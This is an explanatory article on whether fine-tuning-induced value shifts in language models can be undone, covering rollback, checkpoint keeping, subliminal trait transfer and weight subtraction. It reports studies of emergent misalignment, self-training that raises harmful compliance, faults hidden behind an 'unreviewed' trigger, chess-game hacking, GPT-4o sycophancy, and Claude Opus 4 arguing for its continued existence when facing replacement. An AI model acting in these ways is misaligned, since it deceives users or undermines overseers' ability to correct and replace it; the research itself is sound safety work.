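# Reversibility of value changes produced by fine-tuning language models

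## What would it mean to undo a value change in a language model?

Fine-tuning is the further training that developers give a language model after its initial, general training. It can change what the model favours, refuses and recommends, as well as what it can do. Reversibility is the extent to which a developer can later return the model to how it was before such a change. This matters more when a model writes or grades part of its own training data, because the model then contributes to changes in its own values. "How it was" can refer to the numbers inside the model, the answers it gives, the way it reacts to new training, or the world in which people have been using it.

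### How training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then supply prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable.

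Preference optimisation usually follows. Its training data pair a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed reference copy of the model as the baseline. With any of these methods, developers can train all the weights, or freeze them and train only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights.

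### The self-training round

In a self-training round, the model generates or judges data and then trains on it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt and grades each answer three times, from 0 to 5, against written criteria such as relevance and clarity. The procedure averages the grades and pairs the best answer with the worst, unless they tie. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the next model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Over the two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard comparison rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%, and its grading also improved. Yuan and colleagues were measuring how well the model follows instructions, so we cannot tell from their results what happened to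 its values.

Other procedures replace the grading with a filter, for instance one that keeps only correct solutions. The common form is:

weights(t+1) = Train(weights(t), data made by weights(t))

The current weights affect round t+1 both as its starting point and through its data, so a small shift in round t can carry over in two ways. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a case where such a shift is amplified because the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The more the model favours an answer, the more strongly training pushes it towards that answer. If one answer is 1.5 times as probable as another, its reward is higher by about 0.41; if it is four times as probable, the difference is about 1.39. A judge with written criteria need not amplify shifts in this way, since it can give high marks to answers that the model seldom produces.

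A shift can persist through the training data even after the weights are reset. In the language experiments of *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), the small model GPT-2 restarted from its pretrained weights each round, but 4,000 of every 5,000 new training samples came from the model's own output. The paper derives an upper bound on how far a bias can grow in such a loop.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) gives direct evidence that a self-training loop can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. The experiments used two open models with 14 billion weights each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. In one version of the procedure, the model answers a request with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", and is then trained to reproduce that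 answer without the cue. The updated model writes the next answer. On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. A cue that told the model not to help produced no such rise.

These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers reported results from the point in training where validation scores for harm were highest, after excluding models that produced much nonsense. Random harmless prompts did not cause the effect in their preliminary runs, but harmless prompts chosen for the purpose did. They hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer and that the recursion amplifies the shift. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, so any statement about frontier systems is an extrapolation.

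*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes a control for the effect of continued training alone. A gender gap in how well a model recognised people's professions stayed at roughly 11 to 13 over successive rounds of training on human-written text, but reached about 15 to 20 when each round used text from the previous round's model. Training data also need not be about values to affect them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding model became less safe after training on problems and solutions it had generated, and that the loss of safety was larger when the starting model learned from the correct solutions by supervised fine-tuning.

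### Values as answer frequencies

"Values" here means how often a model gives answers of a certain kind to a fixed set of prompts. The word implies nothing about inner experience or conviction. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, made this precise for political and moral topics. They collected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and drew five answers to each from the model. A second model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on topic T is then the average

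v(T) = mean of p(stance | question, answer, T)

over all questions and answers on that topic, which gives one number for each stance. Subtracting v(T) at one checkpoint from v(T) at a later one gives the size of the value shift. On immigration, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights moved 0.38 towards neutral answers after supervised fine-tuning on real chat transcripts. After fine-tuning on a synthetic instruction set it moved only 0.01 towards neutral and 0.15 towards support. Later preference optimisation on standard data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values.

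The definition covers refusals and practical advice equally well. It also makes reversal measurable, since we can check whether the frequencies return to their earlier level. However, it covers only the prompts on the list.

### Emergent misalignment

Many experiments on reversal start from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples develops broadly harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on only insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) narrows the definition by requiring that the harm lie outside the subject of the training data and not be merely a loss of competence.

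Researchers usually measure misalignment with a judge, a second language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the common convention, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice answered 168 prompts eight times each, and 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) counted as misaligned.

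Anyone who wants to show that such a shift has been undone should interpret the percentage of misaligned answers with care. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and threshold rules and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, and found 5.88% of coherent answers misaligned with unpopular aesthetic preferences as the training material and 4.52% with scatological themes. A model that scores 5% after repair could therefore be fully repaired or not, depending on the judge and threshold rule. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ widely across eight separate behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, so the overall rate can return to its old level even if the mix of behaviours has changed.

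What would have to be undone also depends on what caused the change, and researchers disagree about the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o, called a "toxic persona", that raised misalignment when strengthened and lowered it when suppressed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forgetting may also contribute, because new training may overwrite safety behaviour from an earlier stage and let older patterns from pretraining reappear. If a tendency has grown stronger, weakening it may be enough, but lost safety behaviour would have to be trained again. In both cases the experimenters supply the bad examples, so any lessons for models that train on their own output are inferences from these experiments.

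### Four senses of "undone"

A developer who claims to have undone a value shift may be claiming any of four things.

*Same weights* means that every number in the model equals its value in the earlier checkpoint. Rollback achieves this by replacing the current model with that checkpoint. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

*Same behaviour* means that the answer frequencies on a set of tests match the earlier ones, so driving an unwanted behaviour as low as possible may overshoot. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Hints flipped 26.1% of correct answers in the original model, 70.3% after this training, and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples. Most people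 would welcome the lower final rate, but it is about 20 percentage points below the original, so the fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour without restoring the earlier model's behaviour.

*Same response to training* means that the restored model and the original would change in the same way if given the same further training. He and colleagues test something close to this by retraining a repaired model, either on the original bad data or on unrelated reasoning problems, and checking whether the behaviour returns. They report that the behaviour often remains easy to reactivate after supervised fine-tuning. A related measure is relearning savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn a suppressed behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found large savings that long fine-tuning eventually removed.

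*Same world* means everything outside the model is as it would have been without the shift. That includes the people who acted on the model's advice and the text it has already added to future training data.

Models with the same weights behave the same way if the instructions and settings around them are also the same, but they may respond differently to further training. The software that trains a model stores running averages of recent adjustments, and *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that influences in these averages can have no visible effect on the model's output and still show up during later training. Fully restoring a model therefore requires restoring these averages as well as the weights, and even that does not undo the effects the model has already had on the world.

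A model could return to its original behaviour on a test but still respond differently to further training. Suppose a bank has a model that recommends the bank's own loans in 10% of its answers to 500 test questions. After several rounds of self-training that favour answers leading to a sale, the rate is 60%. The bank then trains the model on balanced answers until the rate is 10% again and the results match the original model's on each question. A month later, the bank fine-tunes both the repaired model and the saved original on the same 50 sales transcripts. The repaired model's rate rises to 45%, compared with 14% for the original.

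The nearest measured counterpart is in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of five copies of Qwen3-8B a fault, such as failing to warn of obvious danger, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten attempts to provoke the faults by other means did not distinguish these models from clean controls. The researchers then trained both the faulty models and the controls on 450 open examples of the fault, allowing only 5% of the weights to change. In every case, the model with the hidden fault adopted it more readily than the control. Training too large a fraction of the weights removed this difference. The comparison with the bank is imperfect because the faults were still active behind their trigger, and the right test prompt would have exposed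 them. The experiment does show that models which look alike to an auditor can respond differently to training.

### Why reversibility matters, and an objection

When people supply the training data and a fixed reward model scores the results, developers have a stable reference for detecting errors. Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave up the fixed reward model so that the judge could improve along with the model. As a result, a change in the model can also change the judge, which may then approve answers it should have flagged. Errors in such a loop are likely to be found late, after several rounds and perhaps after release. If the developer can still reverse them, late discovery means lost time and some harm in the meantime; otherwise, the developer has to get every round right as it happens.

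Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give a more pessimistic version of this argument in their essay on what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They imagine developers repeatedly correcting a drifting system, with each correction working a little less well because it removes only the misalignment that the detectors can see. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice, and their small experiment was inconclusive. Drift was small in a Llama model, and it rose and then fell in GPT-4o-mini. The case for reversibility depends not on this scenario but only on some errors going unnoticed for a while and on the earlier values being better than the new ones, which a developer has to establish separately.

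The main objection is that a model that is easy to restore may be just as easy to corrupt again. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That is encouraging, but similarly little training might bring the misalignment back. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment, meaning further training to restore the wanted behaviour, at first seemed almost immediate. Much of this apparent speed was an artefact of the lengths of the training answers. With length held even, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

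The objection is strong against repair by further training, because a model that is easy to change back is also easy to change again. It is much weaker against rollback, because a saved checkpoint is equally easy to load however hard the weights are to retrain. Training may also be able to make good behaviour harder to undo than bad behaviour. He and colleagues taught models to recover from half-finished bad answers, and in most of their settings the bad behaviour was then harder to bring back than after the standard methods. But a method that makes values hard to change would presumably do the same for mistaken values, so a developer who discovered the mistake late would have a harder time retraining the model.

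Neither remedy is enough for self-training, because the developer's own procedure causes the corruption. The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if someone rolled Qwen3 back to 31% compliance and repeated the same recursive training with the same cue, compliance would climb again. The developer therefore has to change the procedure as well as the weights.

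## What does going back to a saved checkpoint restore?

Loading a saved checkpoint restores a model's weights exactly, regardless of what the later training did or whether anyone understands it. But it doesn't restore the other parts of the system that a developer trains and runs.

### What else the developer has to save

Some of these other parts affect the model's next answer, while others matter only when training resumes. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Some chat products also store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. If either has changed since the checkpoint, the restored weights can produce different answers than they did before.

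| Part of the system | What can go wrong if the developer restores only the weights |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The restored model runs under instructions written for its successor |
| Stored user memory | Notes from conversations with the shifted model enter new conversations |
| Optimiser state (running averages of recent adjustments) | The next training steps differ from those the original would have taken |
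| Data order, random seeds, learning rates | A rerun on the same data ends in different weights |
| Reward models and graders | The next round rewards the same answers that caused the shift |
| Preference data | The restored model trains on choices that a shifted model wrote or ranked |

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, worked out what it takes to return to a checkpoint and rerun the training from there exactly. The state at step t is the pair

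S(t) = (weights(t), optimiser state(t)).

For every small batch, a log records the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser step. The hardware, software versions and number format must also stay fixed. Under these conditions, a rerun of Pythia 2.8B, an open model, reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights and the optimiser state. The log was about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. When Abdullah X removed some examples from the training of a smaller Pythia model and packed the rest into new batches, the final weights differed from those of a run that removed the same examples but kept the original batches.

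Each of these runs used a single graphics processor, and Abdullah X makes no claim about training on multiple processors. A developer of a very large model can therefore count on restoring the old weights, but not on exactly reproducing the training that followed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a value shift in a product is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). An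 earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

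The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was not what it wanted, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Afterwards OpenAI said that it would:

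- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a version before release;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The rollback was quick partly because the previous version was recent and had already served the same users. It also removed whatever was good in the update along with the flattery. OpenAI did not report correcting user memories stored while the update was live, so the older model may have continued to read some of them. The company had seen cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

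User ratings, rather than self-training, drove this shift. It still shows that a developer can have the right checkpoint saved but lack the test needed to know that it should go back.

### Slow drift and the choice of checkpoint

OpenAI noticed the change within days because it was conspicuous in ordinary conversation. A self-training loop might move a model much more slowly. Suppose the rate of harmful answers on a fixed test rises by 0.5 percentage points in each round, and an alarm sounds once the rate is 2 points above where it began. Leaving aside sampling error, the alarm sounds at round 4. A full return to the starting checkpoint then costs four rounds of other improvements, such as better code or fewer factual mistakes. In general,

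rounds lost = alarm threshold ÷ drift per round,

rounded up. At 0.1 points a round, the alarm would sound only at round 20. Slower drift is therefore more expensive to undo by rollback, even though the model is no more harmful when the alarm sounds. Halving the threshold to 1 point would halve the loss, but telling so small a change from chance takes more test answers.

The developer could also go back only part of the way. Each additional round undone removes another 0.5 points, so returning to round 3 gives up one round of improvement and leaves the rate 1.5 points too high. If the training procedure stays the same, the alarm sounds again one round later. The outcome is worse if the developer starts measuring drift from the restored checkpoint. The next alarm then comes at round 7, when the true rise is 3.5 points. Going back one round leaves 3 points, and the cycle after that leaves 4.5.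 The model keeps getting worse even though every alarm works as designed and every rollback succeeds. To prevent this, the developer has to measure drift against one fixed early checkpoint.

Returning to a checkpoint from partway through training undoes more of the drift when the drift accelerates, as it can when a model's own preferences determine its rewards. If the drift increases by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 points over five rounds, it totals 3.1 points. Going back two rounds reduces it to 0.7.

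How often to save depends on when the drift starts, which the developer does not know in advance. Suppose four clean rounds pass before someone changes the grader, the rate rises by 0.5 points a round from round 5, and the alarm sounds at round 8. With a checkpoint from every round, the developer can return to round 4 and lose four rounds. With one from every fifth round, the checkpoint at round 5 already contains some drift, so the developer has to return to the starting point and lose all eight. How long to keep checkpoints matters just as much, because a developer who deletes all but the latest three would have none from before the drift began.

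A long series of checkpoints can also help a developer find out when a problem began if the original tests missed it. For example, the developer can write a test for sycophancy and run it on old checkpoints. If the drift only increases and the latest of 16 checkpoints is known to be bad, four tests will identify the first bad one, because each test halves the remaining range.

### Which old weights laboratories promise to keep

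Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is the clearest public promise to preserve model weights. It covers all the company's publicly released models, and models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. The company describes the step as small and low-cost. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the commitments as going beyond anything seen at other labs, but this is one commentator's impression, not a survey of labs.

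Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service, because the cost of service grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for every model.

Anthropic's promise is of limited help with slow drift because it covers finished models, and a developer may need a little-used checkpoint from between two releases. A company could keep the promise and still be able to return only to its last release. Anthropic also made no commitment about optimiser states, graders or training data.

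*On model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights after an emergency shutdown could be reckless if the model has dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, because outsiders might steal the weights or an AI system might copy them out. This objection applies mainly to the shifted model, but rollback needs the earlier one, which the developer would presumably have more reason to trust.

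Rollback replaces one model with another that has different values, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the prospect of such a replacement can affect how a model behaves. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values, and it took misaligned actions when it had no other option. By Anthropic's account, these were not attempts to stop a real rollback. Still, a developer whose model helps run the training system would be wise to keep the checkpoints out of that model's reach.

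### What survives in the developer's own pipeline

After returning to round 0 in the example, the developer will want the four lost rounds back. The quickest way is to reuse the written answers and preference pairs from those rounds, along with any grader fine-tuned along the way and any smaller model distilled from the larger one (trained to imitate it). All of these came from a drifting model, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that deleting the openly harmful answers may not be a sufficient precaution.

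In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on data that the teacher generated but that is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the results, trained a student on them without the instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student had acquired the teacher's preference.

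Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For each dataset, they kept 10,000 sequences containing only three-digit numbers and separators. They then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each. When the teacher preferred wolves, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best adapter size they tried with the standard system prompt. Preferences for cats and eagles also passed to the student, but a preference for dolphins did not.

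The effect depends heavily on a shared starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts Cloud and colleagues' finding that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity. That vector makes the teacher mention the animal more often, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can best reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the love of the animal. A different model does not learn the same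 vector from those numbers. When the researchers reversed the student's change along this vector's direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

Hidden transfer works best when the student and teacher models have the same starting weights. A developer creates this condition by restoring a checkpoint and training it on data from a model that was later trained from that checkpoint. This could bring back the value changes that the rollback was meant to remove.

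In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a study of distillation, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or an account was the right action. The fine-tuned model then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers removed every plan that contained a deletion-related word or tool. They trained the original Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans. This was in effect the same as rolling the model back to before the shift and retraining it on cleaned data from the shifted version.

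On 100 ambiguous tasks, the retrained model chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untouched original. Part of this rise was unrelated to the trait, since the rate also rose to 6.9% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions from the same tasks, and to 16.4% for one whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The training apparently made models commit to an action without investigating. In a more realistic test, where the model could look things up first and its actions took effect, this general increase almost disappeared. The student of the biased teacher still acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, against 4.9% for the student of the teacher that had learned reversible actions. Adding a second language model as an auditor removed only one plan out of 1,200 and did not make the students safer.

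The size of the effect is very uncertain, since three training runs of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Transfer from Llama to Qwen averaged 9 points above Qwen's baseline, less than the rise from random harmless tasks. This is weak evidence that the trait passed from one model family to the other.

Dubiński and colleagues show that more kinds of behaviour can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game, then trained students on number sequences it produced. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. A developer testing reused data for hidden effects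 could easily miss behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Some of these results required training on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words instead of on the text it wrote, and every student showed the behaviour less strongly than its teacher.

Two other papers are relevant to checking reused data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred in all eight new kinds of task tested, and presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own. A test for only the original shift could therefore miss a change in a related behaviour.

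Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large developers. Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA adapters, since it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In the wolf experiment, the rate was 12.9% with an empty system prompt and 50.4% with the one used in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three open models when they trained all the weights. The studies by Dang and colleagues and by Dubiński and colleagues both used adapters. However, Cloud and colleagues obtained their most reliable effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A developer who trains all the weights probably faces less risk, but the evidence for this comes from a few small models and mostly concerns animal preferences.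 The dependence on the system prompt also makes testing harder, because a model that seems unaffected under an auditor's prompt may behave differently under the one it was trained with.

### When the grader carries the shift

A developer may not think of a grader's scores as data from the shifted model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour student models related to them, especially on subjective questions. A grader related to the shifted model could therefore rate the restored model's answers below the shifted model's, making a correct rollback look like a mistake.

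A grader can also pass on a trait through its choices alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a copy instructed to love cats judged them. Each training pair consisted of the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction, labeled as preferred, and the one whose probability rose least, labeled as rejected. DPO on these pairs increased the student's preference for cats relative to a control, and swapping the labels reduced it. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases, which is a concern for self-training. However, the design isolates the bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which an ordinary grader does not do.

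Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, omitted the subtraction. Their student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt, the judge scored each list once, and training made the higher-scoring lists more probable. They compared pairs of runs whose judges favoured different animals. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, text type and animals, the student moved detectably towards the animal its judge favoured. The effect was small. The relative likelihood of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the runs, and in several combinations the student's actual choices hardly changed. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Using a grader from an unrelated family after a rollback may therefore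 reduce the risk, though such a grader can have its own faults.

### The record of data origins

After a rollback, the developer needs to know where each item came from to reuse it safely. The record for each training example should list the checkpoint that wrote it, the system prompt in force, the grader that scored it and the filter it passed. The record for each grader and distilled model should list its training data. An item is suspect if a suspect model wrote it, a suspect grader selected it or it was trained on suspect data. Suppose the shift began in round 5, the round 6 model wrote a set of mathematics solutions, and the developer trained a small grader on them. If that grader later ranked answers from an unrelated model, the rankings are suspect, even though they contain no text from the shifted model and concern only mathematics.

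Knowing which model wrote a dataset also makes hidden traits in it easier to find. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared the meaning of a dataset's answers with that of clean reference answers to identify the topic of a hidden bias. Their method scored 0.83 when they knew the source model and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

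The record should also include what the filters discarded. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 plans in the three main runs, but nearly all of the plans from the control teachers. They suspect that the pattern of surviving tasks may itself have carried the bias, which nobody could then detect by inspecting the surviving plans one at a time. Their evidence for this is weak, and the trait also passed to larger students when the filter removed little.

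With such a record, the developer can choose a checkpoint by its history instead of by its test scores: the latest one saved before the first suspect item entered training. That point may lie a long way back. Abdullah X calculates that if m bad examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the share of training to repeat is on average about

m / (m + 1).

Removing one randomly placed bad example requires repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 requires repeating about 95% of it. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples from the Pythia 2.8B run, the repeat took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

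The calculation holds only if the remaining examples are still good. In a self-training loop, the examples from every later round are suspect too, because the model that wrote them had already learned from the suspect items. Recovery therefore takes more work than skipping the bad items and replaying the log. The restored model has to write the later rounds' data again, under a corrected procedure and with a grader from before the shift.

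## Can the value change be removed while the rest of the training is kept?

Suppose four rounds of self-training made a model better at writing code but also more willing to help with harmful requests. Rolling back to the checkpoint from before those rounds would discard both changes. The developer can keep the coding improvement and remove the other change only if the two can be separated, either in the weights or in the internal activity the weights produce while the model is answering. A developer can try to separate them by shrinking the change that one training stage made to the weights, subtracting an estimate of the value shift from the weights, or suppressing the internal activity associated with the unwanted behaviour.

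### Detaching or rescaling an adapter

A LoRA adapter stores the result of a training stage apart from the original weights. Where the original model used a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + s × B × A

Here B and A are two narrow matrices that the training adjusts, and s is a scale, taken as 1 during training. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 (B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows) adds 262,144. Setting s to 0 removes the adapter and restores the original matrix exactly. Setting s between 0 and 1 keeps that fraction of every change the adapter makes to the matrix.

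Detaching the adapter removes the value shift completely, and the shift returns only if someone reattaches the adapter or repeats the training. But detaching also removes everything else the adapter learned, so if there is only one adapter, this is just a convenient way to roll back the fine-tuning. Rescaling the adapter weakens both the skill and the shift, so it helps only if the shift weakens faster. For example, with the adapter at half strength, the model might keep most of its coding improvement but give few harmful answers. The developer can check this by testing several values of the scaling factor s, with no further training.

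A separate adapter for each round looks more promising, because the developer could remove the round 3 adapter and keep those from rounds 4 and 5. However, the later adapters were trained with the round 3 adapter in place, on data that the round 3 model helped to produce. They may work badly without that adapter, and they may produce the value change themselves.

Another option is to edit the adapter instead of removing it. Safe LoRA compares an aligned model's weights with those of an unaligned version and treats the difference as the direction of safety. Where the adapter's change departs too far from that direction, the method keeps only the part that lies along it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1 8B after fine-tuning it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers.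 On 382 adversarial prompts, fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 11.0% with almost no loss on the Dolly task. In Llama-2 7B, it reduced the share from 21.4% to zero.

### Subtracting a weight difference

The idea of subtracting a behaviour from the weights comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Adding this vector to a model should add the behaviour, and subtracting it should reduce it. For a model that has gained both a skill and a value shift, the developer needs a second training run that produces only the shift:

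new = tuned − k × (value-only run − base)

The number k sets how much to subtract. Suppose the model has just two weights, the first controlling the skill and the second the value. The base model is (2, 1) and the tuned model is (5, 3), so the skill weight has risen by 3 and the value weight by 2. The developer trains the base model on examples that carry only the value shift and gets (2, 3). With k = 1,

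new = (5, 3) − [(2, 3) − (2, 1)] = (5, 3) − (0, 2) = (5, 1)

The skill is intact and the value is back at its starting point. Rescaling the adapter to half strength would have given (3.5, 2), losing half of the skill gain and keeping half of the value shift. With k = 2, the subtraction would overshoot and give (5, −1).

In practice, the value-only run is likely to change the first weight too, because any examples of questions and answers also teach the model something about answering questions. No choice of k can then remove the whole value shift and keep all of the skill gain. If the run ends at (4, 3), the difference is (2, 2), and subtracting it from the tuned model leaves (3, 1). This returns the value to normal but loses two-thirds of the skill gain. Choosing k = 0.5 gives (4, 2), which loses a third of the skill gain and leaves half of the shift.

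To test subtraction on a language model, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% of 1,000 samples, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to make toxic text less probable eliminated toxic outputs but destroyed its ability to predict text.

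This shows that subtraction can weaken a tendency with little compute. But the experiment reduced the tendency in an ordinary model to below its starting level, and did not require separating a value shift from a skill learned in the same training.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtracting a whole toxicity vector, including the directions it shares with other task vectors, lowers a language model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning. Their method compares several task vectors to find the directions they share in each layer, then subtracts only the rest of the toxicity vector. In the example, this would split (2, 2) into a shared part (2, 0) and a unique part (0, 2), and subtracting only the unique part would give (5, 1). On ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, the method reduced toxicity by 47% and preserved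 general performance.

What counts as shared depends on which other task vectors the developer has for comparison. If the skill and the value depend on exactly the same weight, there is no unique part to subtract. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) suggests that real models may be close to this case. It compares the main directions of weight change in harmful fine-tuning, useful fine-tuning on mathematics problems and the original safety alignment. The strongest overlap was between the harmful and the useful changes. The paper concludes that linear methods of this kind cannot cleanly isolate safety in the weights. This is compatible with a 47% reduction in toxicity, but removing the value change completely without losing any of the other training looks unlikely.

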